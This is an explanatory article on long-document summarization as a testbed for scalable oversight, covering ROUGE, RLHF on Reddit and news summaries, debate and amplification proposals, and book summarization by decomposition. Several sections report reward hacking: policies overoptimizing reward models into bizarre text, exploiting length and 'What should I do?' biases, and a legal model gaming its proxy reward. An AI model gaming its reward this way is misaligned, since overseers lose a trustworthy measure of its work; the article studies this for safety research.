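# Long-document summarization as an early testbed for scalable oversight

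## Judging work that people cannot fully check

Long-document summarization is the task of writing a short account of a long text, such as a report, a film script or a novel. Between 2019 and 2022 researchers, mostly at the AI company OpenAI, used it as a test case for scalable oversight, the AI safety problem of how to give an AI system reliable feedback on work that people cannot easily or fully check. Typically, a rater, someone paid to write, compare or score summaries, must judge a 300-word summary of a novel she has not read. She can tell whether it is well written and coherent, but she would have to spend many hours reading the book to know whether the heroine really marries the doctor or whether the summary leaves out a murder. Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021), in *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, estimated that having people read each book first would make every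 judgment more than fifty times as expensive.

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) gives the classic statement of the problem, using the example of a robot that cleans an office. Its designers would like to reward it according to how happy the user would be after "a few hours looking at the result in detail". That would take too long to do for every training example, so they use signals that are easier to check, such as whether any dirt is visible. A robot that learns from visible dirt alone has a reason to sweep the mess under the rug. Scalable oversight in this sense is the problem of getting good behavior when the designers have a sound way to evaluate the work but it is too slow to use often. The paper suggests studying this with agents that see their reward on only a small fraction of attempts, while the researchers score them on all attempts. Such an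 agent has to learn which easily checked signals predict the reward, and under what conditions.

*Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) later gave a more demanding definition of scalable oversight, as supervising systems that may outperform people at most of the skills a task requires. The rater judging a summary of a novel lacks time, and could check it if she had a free week, but a week would not help her judge a proof in a branch of mathematics she has never studied. The survey *AI Alignment* (2023) lists both difficulties, the cost of frequent evaluation and the complexity of what the AI does, and puts book summarization under complexity. That classification is debatable, since most adults can judge a summary of a novel once they have read the novel.

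### Why a summary has no automatic score

A program can score a finished game of Go by counting, but no comparable rule exists for summaries, especially abstractive ones. An extractive summary copies sentences from its source text, while an abstractive summary puts the main content into new words, so two good abstractive summaries of the same novel may not share a single sentence.

Researchers have long made do with ROUGE (Recall-Oriented Understudy for Gisting Evaluation), which Chin-Yew Lin presented in *ROUGE* (2004). A person writes a reference summary, and a program counts the words or word sequences it shares with the machine's summary. ROUGE-1 counts single words, and ROUGE-2 counts pairs of adjacent words. ROUGE-L uses the length of the longest series of words that appears in both texts in the same order, even if other words come between them. Dividing the count by the length of the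 reference rewards coverage, while dividing it by the length of the machine's summary rewards brevity. Papers commonly report a combination of the two. Scores run from 0 to 1, though many authors multiply them by 100.

ROUGE measures how much a summary's wording overlaps with a reference summary, so it can score a false summary above an accurate one. If the reference is "The captain sinks the ship to save the crew", a machine-written summary that says "The crew sinks the ship to save the captain" scores 1.0 on ROUGE-1 because all nine words match. It also scores 0.88 on ROUGE-2 and 0.78 on ROUGE-L. The accurate summary "He scuttles his vessel so that his sailors live" scores 0 on all three.

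Real systems make errors of this kind. Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020), in *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, had annotators check one-sentence summaries of 500 BBC news articles. One article reported that Zac Goldsmith had won the Conservative nomination for mayor of London. One model produced a summary in which "UKIP leader Nigel Goldsmith" had been elected mayor, getting the party, the first name and the event wrong. This summary had a ROUGE-1 score of 45.7 out of 100, while the best system in the study averaged only 38.4 across all the articles. An accurate summary of the same article scored higher, at 66.7. But across the whole sample, ROUGE correlated only weakly with the annotators' judgments of faithfulness (whether the source supports everything the summary says), with coefficients between 0.16 and 0.20, where 1 means perfect agreement in ranking.

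The annotators found unsupported content in more than 70% of the models' summaries, but also in 77% of the introductory sentences that BBC journalists had written for the articles. These introductions often contained true facts that the rest of the article left out, so a model that learns to imitate them also learns to add material that is not in the source.

These problems are worse for longer texts. In *Agent-as-Judge for Factual Summarization of Long Narratives*, Jeong, Kim and colleagues (2025) had a language model introduce factual errors into every sentence of human-written film summaries by swapping a few words. ROUGE-L, measured against the originals, fell only from 100 to 81.6. For summaries of whole books, the three common versions of ROUGE had correlations of −0.20 to −0.04 with human judgments of factual accuracy, so they are useless for measuring it. ROUGE also requires a reference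 summary, and someone has to read the whole book to write one.

### Learning from raters' choices

The alternative is to train on people's judgments directly. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) did this with a three-step procedure, usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Wu and colleagues followed it closely in their experiment on books.

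Researchers start with a language model that has already learned to predict the next word or piece of a word from a very large body of text. They then train it on summaries that people have written, so that it assigns those summaries a higher probability. This method, called behavioral cloning, produces a usable summarizer, but its objective is crude. It does not distinguish between inventing a fact and using a different synonym from the human writer's, and it rewards the model for imitating careless examples as well as careful ones.

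The next step is to build a reward model. A rater sees a source with two summaries, A and B, and picks the better one. Researchers take a copy of the cloned model, add a final layer that outputs a single number r, and train it to give higher numbers to the summaries that raters pick. When the rater has picked A, the loss, which is the quantity that training tries to make small, is

loss = −log σ(r(A) − r(B))

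Here σ is the sigmoid function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. If A scores 1.2 and B scores 0.2, the difference is 1, and σ(1) is about 0.73, so the reward model predicts a 73% chance that the rater prefers A. She did prefer A, so the loss is only about 0.31. If she had picked B, the loss would have been −log 0.27, about 1.31, and training would have made a larger correction. Only the difference between the scores matters, so scores of 101.2 and 100.2 would give the same prediction. Stiennon and colleagues therefore shifted the scores after training so that the human-written reference summaries averaged zero.

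A reward model of this kind predicts what raters choose. If raters regularly prefer a confident falsehood because they cannot detect it, a reward model that predicts their choices perfectly will give the falsehood the higher score.

Reinforcement learning comes last. The policy, which is the model that will write the summaries, starts out as the cloned model. It writes a summary, the reward model scores the finished text, and an algorithm called PPO (proximal policy optimization) adjusts the policy so that high-scoring summaries become more likely. The danger is that the reward model has learned from a limited range of summaries, and a policy that wanders outside that range may come across bad text that happens to score well. Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018), in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, show this happening in an Atari game. An agent trained against a fixed reward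 model, and its score from that model kept climbing while its actual score in the game collapsed. To limit the risk, Stiennon and colleagues subtracted a penalty from the reward:

R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log[π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)]

In this formula, x is the source, y is the summary, π(y|x) is the probability that the policy writes y given x, π₀(y|x) is the same probability for the cloned model, and β sets the strength of the penalty. If the policy becomes 100 times as likely as the cloned model to write a particular summary, the log ratio is the natural logarithm of 100, about 4.6. With an illustrative β of 0.1, that summary loses 0.46 points of reward. A summary that both models are equally likely to write loses nothing. The average log ratio over the policy's own summaries is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another, so researchers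 call this a KL penalty. The penalty keeps the policy near its starting point, where it writes the kinds of text that the reward model can score meaningfully. It also discourages the policy from settling on one stock type of summary.

### Three proposals from 2018

The KL penalty does not help when a rater cannot tell which summary is better. In 2018, researchers at OpenAI and at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, published three proposals for that situation, all of which use AI to help people judge AI. These proposals are still mostly confined to research. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports no documented case of a leading AI lab using scalable oversight protocols in production.

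*Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) describes iterated amplification, in which a human expert trains a model with the help of copies of that model. The expert breaks a question into subquestions, the copies answer them, and the expert combines the answers. The model then learns to give the combined answer in one step. At first the copies are useless and the expert can answer only easy questions. Once the model has learned those, the expert can use its help on slightly harder ones, and the cycle repeats. To compare two plans for a city's transit system, the expert might ask separately about cost, usefulness and risks, then decide how to weigh the answers. The expert can also work on a document too large to take in whole by looking at small parts of it as needed, which makes the idea attractive for books. The proposal requires that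 a person coordinating several copies do better than one copy alone, and an improvement of 10% would be enough. It does not require that finished answers be easy to check. Christiano and colleagues tested the scheme on five toy problems, such as finding the shortest path through a network of 64 points, with a hand-coded program in place of the human. The model learned almost as quickly as one trained on the correct answers. They acknowledge that this leaves open whether people can split up real tasks.

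*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposes a method in which two AI systems answer a question and then take turns making short statements, and a human judge decides which of them said the most useful true things. If the question is where to go on vacation, one system might say Alaska and the other Bali. The first objects that the judge's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and the second replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge has to assess only the line of argument that the debaters chose to contest, not every consideration. When the material is too big to show her, the debaters can reveal small parts of it, provided that they cannot fake what they reveal. The method depends on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie. Irving and colleagues support this claim with an analogy from complexity theory, in which a simple,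 fast algorithm stands in for the judge. An algorithm that checks finished answers can handle problems in the class NP, whose solutions are quick to verify even when they are hard to find. If both sides play perfectly, an algorithm that judges debates can handle PSPACE, a class believed to be much larger. Human judges are not algorithms, however, and the original argument let the honest side carry out an exponential number of computing steps. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) introduced protocols in which the honest side can win with a far smaller, polynomial number of steps, even against a dishonest side that uses exponentially many. Experiments in which judges could not read the disputed text came later.

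Leike and colleagues' proposal, recursive reward modeling, builds most directly on the training procedure above. It explicitly assumes that, for many tasks, evaluating an outcome is easier than producing it. The user trains one agent on a task that she can judge alone, and that agent then helps her judge the next agent's work on a harder task. For example, to reward an agent that writes fantasy novels properly, the user would have to read the whole of each novel. Helper agents instead summarize the plot, describe how the characters develop and check the grammar, all of which is easier than writing a novel. Leike and colleagues concede that the assumption fails for yes-or-no questions, where judging a bare answer can be as hard as finding it, but they expect it to hold again if the user also demands an explanation. They also warn that the helpers must cover every aspect of the work, because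 the new agent is unconstrained on any aspect they neglect. They leave open whether mistakes accumulate from one agent to the next. If a helper gets the plot wrong, it will distort the user's rating of the novel, which is then used to train the novel-writing agent, and a user who has not read the book has no direct way to notice.

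## 2019–2020: Training on ratings of short summaries

OpenAI's researchers started with texts short enough for raters to read in full. If a rater can check a summary against the whole source and still picks a bad one, the likely cause is carelessness or unclear instructions. The researchers ran two experiments under these conditions, publishing the first in September 2019 and the second a year later.

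### Raters who rewarded copying

Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, trained GPT-2, an OpenAI language model with 774 million parameters (adjustable numbers), on four tasks. For the two style tasks, the model continued a passage from a book, either in a positive and happy tone or with vivid physical description. For the other two, it summarized news articles from CNN and the Daily Mail and posts from Reddit. The researchers cut every article and post to at most 500 tokens (words or pieces of words), which takes a couple of minutes to read.

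Raters from the data-labeling company Scale AI picked the best of four outputs. Reading the source takes most of the effort, so it pays to get a judgment on four summaries out of one reading. The loss for the reward model extends the two-summary version to four:

loss = −log [e^r(b) / (e^r(1) + e^r(2) + e^r(3) + e^r(4))]

Here b is the output the rater picked. If the four outputs score 2, 1, 1 and 0, the reward model predicts a 53% chance that the rater picks the first.

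The style tasks needed only 5,000 comparisons. Raters preferred the trained model's continuations to those of the original GPT-2 88% of the time for positive tone and 86% for description. Summarization took 60,000 comparisons, which the researchers collected "online", sending raters new summaries while the policy was still training and retraining the reward model 19 times.

The raters preferred the policy's summaries to the human-written reference summaries for 96% of Reddit posts and 84% of news articles. But the policy had mostly learned to copy whole sentences from the source. The table compares it with three other versions of GPT-2, using figures from the paper and from OpenAI's companion post, *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019). The researchers judged accuracy themselves, on 30 Reddit posts and 30 news articles.

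| Version of GPT-2 | News: sentences copied | News: accurate summaries | Reddit: sentences copied | Reddit: accurate summaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 8% | 6 of 30 | 4% | 6 of 30 |
| Behavioral cloning | 16% | 19 of 30 | 3% | 8 of 30 |
| Behavioral cloning, then RLHF | 30% | 20 of 30 | 6% | 11 of 30 |
| RLHF alone | 98% | 29 of 30 | 71% | 26 of 30 |

The versions that paraphrased often got the facts wrong, for example by swapping names. The copying policy was far more accurate, and it copied selectively. It began its summary with the first three words of the source for 28% of all Reddit posts, but for only 0.2% of posts that opened with "hi", "hey" or something similar. But GPT-2 already skipped such openings before the training, so the reward model may not be the reason.

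Training made copying more common partly because copying is the easiest way to be accurate. The instructions required raters to mark down summaries that included information missing from the text, but had no rule against copying. GPT-2 already copied occasionally, and because those summaries were accurate and raters picked them, training reinforced copying.

Raters preferred copied sentences to the reference summaries, which the researchers considered accurate and better at conveying the overall message. They chose lead-3, a baseline that copies the first three sentences of the source, over the reference summary for 97% of Reddit posts and 89% of news articles. Lead-3 also narrowly beat the RLHF policy. OpenAI attributed this to haste. A rater who recognizes a sentence from the source knows at once that it is accurate, but needs longer to judge a paraphrase or decide whether the copied sentence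 is the one that matters. OpenAI's post describes the raters' shortcut as "if the summary copies, then select it." A reward model trained on such choices gives copied text a high score, so the policy learns to copy.

The researchers inferred this habit from the pattern of choices, so the evidence for it is indirect. When two researchers each picked the best of four Reddit summaries, they agreed 61% of the time, compared with 25% by chance. Two raters agreed 46% of the time, and a researcher and a rater only 38%. These rates offer some support for the idea that the raters may have shared a standard different from the researchers' own, although the margins of error, 2 and 5 points, leave room for doubt.

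Ziegler and colleagues concluded that poor rating quality was the main limit on their summarizers, and that online collection had made it worse. Ratings had to come back within about half an hour, which left little time for checking. By the time anyone noticed a rater's poor work, the reward model might already have been trained on it. They proposed collecting ratings in large batches instead, retraining the reward model after each batch and then keeping it fixed while the policy trained against it. They also suspected that asking raters which summary was best was too vague. Honest people will disagree about whether an accurate but incomplete summary is better than a complete but clumsy one. Asking raters to describe what is wrong with a summary might give more consistent answers.

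The same paper reports an accident in one of the style tasks. A programming error flipped the signs of both the reward and the KL penalty, so training pushed the policy toward the text raters liked least while keeping its English fluent. The instructions had told raters to give sexually explicit text very low ratings, and the policy soon produced nothing else. The researchers were asleep during training and noticed the problem only after it had finished. Ziegler and colleagues suggest giving raters a way to halt training, which they did not have in this run.

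### Closer work with raters

Stiennon and colleagues, who included most of the 2019 authors, changed how they worked with raters and concentrated on the Reddit posts. These come from TL;DR, a dataset of about 3 million posts that Michael Völske and colleagues compiled in 2017. The name stands for "too long; didn't read", the label Reddit users put on short summaries of their own posts. The OpenAI team removed duplicates, kept only forums that a general reader would understand, and dropped posts longer than 512 tokens. They also kept only posts whose summaries had 24 to 48 tokens, to limit the effect of length. This left 123,169 posts, nearly two-thirds of them about relationships and dating. Researchers have since used the dataset for many other experiments, including tests of AI raters.

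The team hired about 80 contractors and, according to OpenAI's *Learning to summarize with human feedback*, paid them by the hour rather than by the summary. New raters went through paid training on a shared set of examples, and for some of these they were immediately shown which summary the researchers had chosen and why. Before reading a post, raters wrote down what they took each summary to mean, which exposed ambiguities they might have missed after reading the post. They then read the post and marked on a nine-point scale how confident they were that one summary was better. Between 10% and 20% of each rater's comparisons came from a common pool, so the researchers could see who disagreed with whom. The researchers also answered questions in a chat room, held video calls about disputed cases and fired the weakest performers. The team collected ratings in batches, as the 2019 paper had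 recommended.

On one set of comparisons that the researchers had also judged, raters agreed with researchers 77% of the time (±2 points), where chance would give 50%. Researchers agreed with one another 73% of the time (±4 points), which is about the same given the margins of error. Across all the training data, the estimated agreement between raters and researchers was lower, at 73%. Taking the majority vote of three raters, where this was possible, increased agreement with researchers from 72% to 77%, so some of the disagreement was random error.

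Some of the disagreement among raters was about what a summary is for, rather than the result of error. In one post, a bride whose mother left when she was 14 worries that she will burst into tears while trying on wedding dresses and offend her future mother-in-law. She is also having trouble organizing her bridesmaids. One summary says that she has doubts about trying on dresses and about her bridal party, though she never quite expresses the doubt about dresses. The other says only that she expects to cry and offend her mother-in-law, which is accurate but leaves out most of the post. All seven raters could read the post, which takes about a minute. Four chose the broader summary and three chose the accurate one.

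### Results, and what produced them

The researchers trained policies with 1.3 billion and 6.7 billion parameters on 64,832 comparisons. Raters preferred the smaller policy's summaries to the Reddit users' own 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a cloned model ten times its size and about 70% for the larger policy. When raters scored summaries from 1 to 7 for overall quality, they gave the larger policy's summaries a 7 45% of the time, compared with 23% for the Reddit users' summaries and 20% for those of a cloned model of the same size. The biggest gains were in coverage, meaning how much of the post's important information the summary included.

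The reference summaries were easy to beat, because Reddit users had written them quickly at the end of their posts without trying to write the best possible summary. A referee for *Learning to summarize with human feedback* (2020) called such references "usually noisy" in a report published by NeurIPS, the machine-learning conference that accepted the paper. Because the references were weak, OpenAI acknowledged that its policies had probably not reached human-level performance. The team also did not test a model trained to imitate good summaries written by paid writers. The ratings took thousands of hours of work, and spending as much again on writing was too expensive. The results therefore do not establish that raters' time is better spent rating summaries than writing them.

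The copying problem disappeared. Stiennon and colleagues measured the longest series of adjacent word pairs that a summary shared with its post in the same order. It covered 46% of the larger policy's summaries, slightly less than the 49% for the cloned model from which that policy started. Closer work with raters may not be why copying disappeared, because the team also used bigger models and began reinforcement learning from a cloned model. Ziegler and colleagues had already found that starting from a cloned model cut copying on Reddit posts from 71% of sentences to 6%, with the old raters.

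The 2020 paper also complicates the earlier explanation that raters were lazy. On news articles, the new, better-trained raters still preferred lead-3 to the reference summaries. Expecting a mistake, the researchers examined the 20 cases out of 143 in which a rater favored lead-3 by at least 3 points, and they mostly agreed with the rater. In 13 of the 20, the reference omitted a key point, often because its writer assumed the reader had seen the headline, and in 10 it included information that was not in the article. At least for news, a preference for the first three sentences is weak evidence of carelessness. The evidence of carelessness is stronger for Reddit, where the 2019 raters chose lead-3 almost every time, while the 2020 raters scored simple copying baselines poorly.

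Without further training, the policies also worked on news articles, which are more than twice as long as the Reddit posts. The larger policy averaged 5.25 on the 7-point scale. A cloned model trained only on Reddit scored 4.41, a cloned model trained on news summaries scored 5.40, and the human references scored 5.54. The reward model also transferred, agreeing with raters' choices between news summaries 66.5% of the time, while raters agreed with one another 66.9% of the time.

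### Longer summaries win

Raters tended to prefer longer summaries, so the policies learned to write summaries close to the maximum of 48 tokens. This makes the main results harder to interpret. A longer summary can include more of the post, which is a real advantage, but a policy can learn to write up to the limit without learning much about summarizing.

To separate the two, Stiennon and colleagues fitted a logistic regression to the raters' choices. In essence, it models the probability that a rater prefers a summary from policy A to one from policy B as

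σ(q(A) − q(B) + c · log[length of A's summary / length of B's summary])

where σ is the sigmoid function, each policy has a fixed quality q, and c measures how much raters favor length. When the two summaries are equally long, the logarithm is zero and only the difference in quality remains. On this calculation the larger policy's preference rate against the reference summaries fell from 70% to 65%. Length accounted for about a third of its advantage over the cloned model of the same size. As a further check, the researchers compared summaries within narrow bands of length, and the policy beat the cloned model in every band.

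The length control is less convincing for news. The policy's summaries averaged 175 characters and the references 314, and the researchers estimated that each extra 100 characters would add 0.87 points to the policy's score. That would put it well above the references at equal length, and OpenAI reports that it rates higher after adjusting for length. But the policy's summary lengths had a standard deviation of only 30 characters, so a 314-character summary would be more than four standard deviations above its average. The comparison depends on quality continuing to rise at the same rate at lengths the policy hardly ever produced.

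The reward model also favored longer summaries more than the raters did. The team asked raters to improve existing summaries with small edits, then asked other people to compare the versions. When an edit made a summary longer, people preferred the edited version 88.6% of the time and the larger reward model chose it 89.2% of the time. When an edit made a summary shorter, people preferred the edited version 76.2% of the time and the model chose it 66.0% of the time.

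The Reddit experiment limited this bias by allowing only a narrow range of summary lengths. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal (2023) studied RLHF in three other settings, including dialogue and answering questions from web pages, and found that most of the increase in reward came from longer outputs. Training on a reward that measured only length reproduced most of the improvement over cloned models. Interventions during training gave limited help because the bias came mainly from the reward models, which had learned it from the comparison data.

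### How well the quality controls answer their critics

Hagendorff and Fabi (2023), in *Methodological reflections for AI alignment research using human feedback*, examined both experiments in light of research methods in psychology. They worry that unmotivated raters miss errors, especially if they are paid per summary, and that raters reward length and copying. They also worry that raters' backgrounds bias what they consider important, and that the researchers' own agreement is an unreliable standard. They suggest clear criteria, practice trials with feedback, regular checks against expert ratings, and better-chosen raters.

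Stiennon and colleagues had already done much of this. They paid raters by the hour, though they also required a minimum speed. They trained raters with feedback, checked them against researchers throughout, and measured both copying and length. Hagendorff and Fabi suggest discarding data from raters who stray too far from the experts, but when Stiennon and colleagues left out the raters who agreed least with researchers, the reward model did not improve. Dropping low-confidence ratings made it worse. Noisy ratings still contain information, and a reward model can average out the noise.

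The criticism about length is stronger. Hagendorff and Fabi propose making "condensation" one of four criteria, alongside accuracy, coverage and fluency. The 2020 instructions listed conciseness fifth among six qualities, in descending order of weight. When raters used separate scales, they scored coherence, accuracy, coverage and overall quality, so they could reward a summary for including more but had no separate scale for penalizing long-windedness.

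Hagendorff and Fabi argue that the summaries probably neglect what matters to older and nonbinary people, because the raters were mostly aged 20 to 29 and none identified as nonbinary. The survey does not quite support the premise about age. Only 21 raters answered it, of whom 43% were in their twenties and 48% were in their thirties or forties. None was over 60. Neither paper tests whether the raters' age or gender affected the summaries. Stiennon and colleagues thought it was fairly straightforward to say what makes a good summary, but that affected groups should help set the standard on more contentious tasks. Hagendorff and Fabi reply that summarizing machines may come to shape how people see the world, so the question of who sets the standard should be addressed now.

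Hagendorff and Fabi's most useful point is that groups often converge because people want to conform, without their judgments getting any better. This applies to the researchers, who agreed about 95% of the time after discussing a comparison with each other. Stiennon and colleagues did not rely on that figure, but a similar doubt applies to the 77% agreement between raters and researchers. The researchers had trained the raters to agree with them and let go of those who did not, so high agreement shows that the training worked but cannot reveal a mistake that both groups make. This matters little for a Reddit post, because anyone can read the post and look for such mistakes.

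### Training too hard against the reward model

Even with good ratings, a reward model only approximates what raters want. Stiennon and colleagues tested how hard they could train a policy against one before its scores became useless. They trained a series of policies against an earlier version of their 1.3-billion-parameter reward model, changing only β, the strength of the KL penalty that keeps a policy near the cloned model. In related runs, β values of 0.10, 0.07 and 0.05 produced policies at KL divergences of 3.8, 9.4 and 19.0 nats (the unit of KL when the logarithm is natural). The most extreme policy in the series reached about 250 nats, which means that, on average, its summaries were roughly e^250, or 10^108, times as likely to come from it as from the cloned model.

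Raters then compared each policy's summaries with the reference summaries, and the researchers compared the results with the reward model's predictions. With light training, both the predicted and the actual preference for the policy's summaries rose. With more training, the policies overoptimized the reward model, and its predictions kept rising while the raters' actual preference leveled off and fell. Eventually the reward model's scores became anticorrelated with what people preferred. According to OpenAI, the best summaries had about the same predicted reward as the 99th percentile of the human-written ones. The reward model could be used to train a policy up to the level of the best reference summaries, but its training data contained hardly anything that scored higher, and it was unreliable beyond that point.

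The summaries from the 250-nat policy are bizarre. For a post by a 28-year-old man who wonders whether he is too old to take up gymnastics, it produced "28yo dude stubbornly postponees start pursuing gymnastics hobby", followed by a string of question marks, some misspelled remarks about his fitness and a profane plea for a change of policy. Its summary of a post about a landlord who would not fix a fridge followed almost the same pattern, including the word "stubbornly" and the plea at the end. The summaries still convey roughly what each post is about. Raters would not have preferred them, but the reward model was trained before raters had seen any summaries like these.

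A test of the final reward models may explain the pleas. The researchers took reference summaries from a forum where people tell embarrassing stories and do not ask for advice, and added "What should I do?" to the end. The 1.3-billion-parameter reward model scored the version with the added question higher about two-thirds of the time. Most of its training data came from people seeking relationship advice, so it had probably learned that good summaries end with a request for help. The larger reward model made this mistake only about a quarter of the time.

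ROUGE was a worse training target than a reward model. The team generated up to 2,048 summaries of a post with the cloned model and kept the one that scored highest, a method called best-of-n sampling. Quality peaked earlier and at a much lower level when they selected by ROUGE than by a reward model. For their final summarizers they used a β of 0.05, which left the policies 14 and 18 nats from their starting points. They also trained the final reward model on new ratings of summaries from policies trained against the previous reward model, including about 8,700 comparisons between two summaries from the same policy.

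### What later work has established about overoptimization

Tracing the whole curve with human raters is expensive. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, therefore replaced the rater with a large "gold" reward model and treated its scores as the truth. The gold model labeled 100,000 pairs of responses to general instructions. The researchers trained smaller proxy reward models on those labels, optimized policies against the proxies, and used the gold model to see how good the policies really were. Writing d for the square root of the KL divergence, they found that the gold score followed one formula for best-of-n sampling and another for reinforcement learning:

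best-of-n: R = d(a − b·d)

reinforcement learning: R = d(a − b·log d)

The constant a describes how much the policy gains at first, and b describes how quickly the proxy's errors offset that gain. For best-of-n, the gold score peaks at d = a/(2b). With illustrative values of a = 1 and b = 0.1, the gain peaks at 2.5 when d = 5 (25 nats) and returns to zero when d = 10 (100 nats). The researchers chose the best-of-n formula using samples of up to 1,000 responses, and it correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

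Larger proxies and more comparisons delayed the decline, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the proxies did hardly better than chance. Making the policy larger did not make overoptimization worse. The KL penalty was less useful than its standard use suggests. Policies trained with and without it had the same gold score at any given distance from the starting point, so adding it was like stopping training earlier. Gao and colleagues caution that this result may depend on their settings.

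They also considered why true quality falls instead of leveling off. Suppose a proxy score is true quality plus random noise, and both average zero. Selecting high scorers then selects partly for luck. If quality and noise are normally distributed with equal variance, a response that scores 2 has an expected true quality of 1. This explains why high-scoring responses tend to be worse than their scores, but under these assumptions higher scores still mean better responses on average. A decline in true quality requires something else, such as a proxy that becomes inaccurate on responses unlike those it was trained on, as the Reddit reward model did.

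In this setup the gold model is right by definition. The experiments measure how far a policy drifts from what its labeler would choose, so they would not detect a labeler who consistently chooses wrongly. Raters made this kind of error in 2019 when they favored copying, and a reward model that predicted their choices perfectly would have reproduced it.

Some newer techniques, such as direct preference optimization, skip the reward model and train the policy directly on the comparisons. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that overoptimization degrades these techniques in the same way, and that Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning also fits them when GPT-4 judges quality. It also shows that correcting for length does not solve the problem and may make it worse. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*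 (2023) reports that using several reward models together reduces overoptimization.

How much training a given set of ratings can support became clearer in 2026. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, proved that, in a simplified model, the achievable gain grows roughly as

√min(log M, K)

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL divergence that the policy may use. Experiments with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and up to 300,000 comparisons fitted the formula closely. It implies steeply diminishing returns. Going from a thousand comparisons to a million doubles log M, so it increases the attainable gain by a factor of only about 1.4. It also implies that K should grow in step with log M, because a larger K risks overoptimization and a smaller one wastes data. For the 64,832 comparisons in the Reddit experiment, log M is about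 11, not far from the 14 and 18 nats of the final summarizers. The match is only a rough one, since the formula leaves out constants and reinforcement learning uses more KL than best-of-n sampling to achieve the same gain.

Training against a flawed reward model does not always make quality rise and then fall. In an example from *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026), a proxy overstates every score by the same amount but still ranks all the responses correctly, so selecting by it does no harm. The damage depends on whether the proxy's errors favor something that the policy can easily produce more of. In *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026), a reward model had accidentally learned to give high scores to responses containing apologies. *Better Call Reward* (2026) describes a legal model whose proxy reward climbed during training while its accuracy on 320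 test questions fell by 43 percentage points. Its answers came to contain more citations and legal jargon, and grew by an average of 86 words.

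## 2021: Summarizing whole books in small, checkable steps

A rater can check a summary of a Reddit post by rereading the post in a minute, but rereading a novel would take more than a working day. Wu and colleagues, all but one of whom had worked on the Reddit experiment, kept its training procedure but changed what they asked raters to judge. They used task decomposition, splitting a task too large to check into smaller tasks that a person can check. During training, raters compared a summary of a page or two with those pages, or a summary of ten short summaries with those ten summaries, but never a summary of a novel with the novel itself.

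### Cutting up a book

The policies were versions of GPT-3, OpenAI's language model from 2020, with 6 billion and 175 billion parameters. GPT-3 takes in only 2,048 tokens at a time, roughly 1,500 words, so it could not read a whole book either. The procedure for dividing up the work is short:

```
summarize(text):
    if the text is short enough:
        write a summary of it
    otherwise:
        cut the text into pieces
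        summarize(each piece), in order
        join those summaries and write a summary of the result
```

An ordinary program cuts the book into passages. It tries to cut at chapter endings and blank lines, and it varies the exact places at random, so one model can produce several different summaries of the same book. The policy writes every summary. The result is a tree, with passages of the book at the bottom and a single summary at the top. Summarizing a passage of the book is a leaf task, and summarizing a set of earlier summaries is a composition task. The height of a task is the number of levels below it.

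| Height | What the policy summarizes | Longest summary allowed | Tasks in an average book |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (leaf) | About 600 tokens of the book | 128 tokens | About 200 |
| 1 | 10–13 leaf summaries | 192 tokens | About 20 |
| 2 | Up to 8 summaries from height 1 | 384 tokens | About 3 |
| 3 | The summaries from height 2 | 384 tokens | 1 |

Each step is meant to shrink the text by a factor of 5 to 10. An average book needs about 224 summaries, and nine-tenths of them are leaf tasks. A longer book has more leaf tasks and occasionally a fourth level of composition, but no single task gets bigger. The procedure therefore works for books of any length, including those longer than any in the training data.

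All the tasks have the same form, so one model can do them all. Wu and colleagues at first trained separate models for heights 0 and 1, but found that a single model worked better.

A passage from the middle of a book is often hard to understand by itself. If it begins "She signed it and handed back the pen", neither the policy nor a rater can tell who signed what. The program therefore puts earlier summaries from the same level before the text to be summarized. When the policy summarizes pages 5 and 6, for example, it also receives the end of the summaries of pages 1 to 4. The program includes as many of these as will fit and drops the oldest first. In a leaf task, the passage and the new summary take up about 730 of the 2,048 tokens, which leaves room for at least ten earlier summaries. At height 1, an input of thirteen maximum-length summaries would leave room for only one earlier summary,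 although most summaries are shorter. The team also tried supplying the preceding pages themselves, which worked less well because so few of them fit.

### Romeo and Juliet, from 25,433 words to 116

OpenAI published a web page on which readers could explore the trees for several well-known works. *OpenAI Summarizing Books*, from the newsletter Dynamically Typed, gives that page's figures for *Romeo and Juliet*:

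| Stage | Number of texts | Total words | Average words per text |
|---|---|---|---|
| The play | 72 passages | 25,433 | 353 |
| Leaf summaries | 72 | 5,809 | 81 |
| Summaries of those summaries | 7 | 692 | 99 |
| Final summary | 1 | 116 | 116 |

The three steps shrink the text by factors of 4.4, 8.4 and 6.0, or about 219 altogether. The play is about a quarter as long as the average book in the training data, so its tree has one fewer level, with 80 tasks in total. At 240 words a minute, a person would need about an hour and three-quarters to read the play, but under three minutes to read the 692 words on which the final summary is based.

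One of the low-level summaries appears in *Look Ma, I shrunk Shakespeare!*, an article from the Indian business school Praxis. It follows the balcony scene almost line by line. Juliet asks Romeo if he is Romeo and a Montague, and he says that he is neither. She asks how he got into the garden, and he says that love helped him over the walls. The summary leaves out a condition in Romeo's first answer, since in the play he offers to be neither if Juliet dislikes either name. A rater who has the passage can see this and decide whether it matters. At the next level, a rater sees only the statement that Romeo says he is neither, and she is judging a much coarser summary, with about ten words for each passage of the play.

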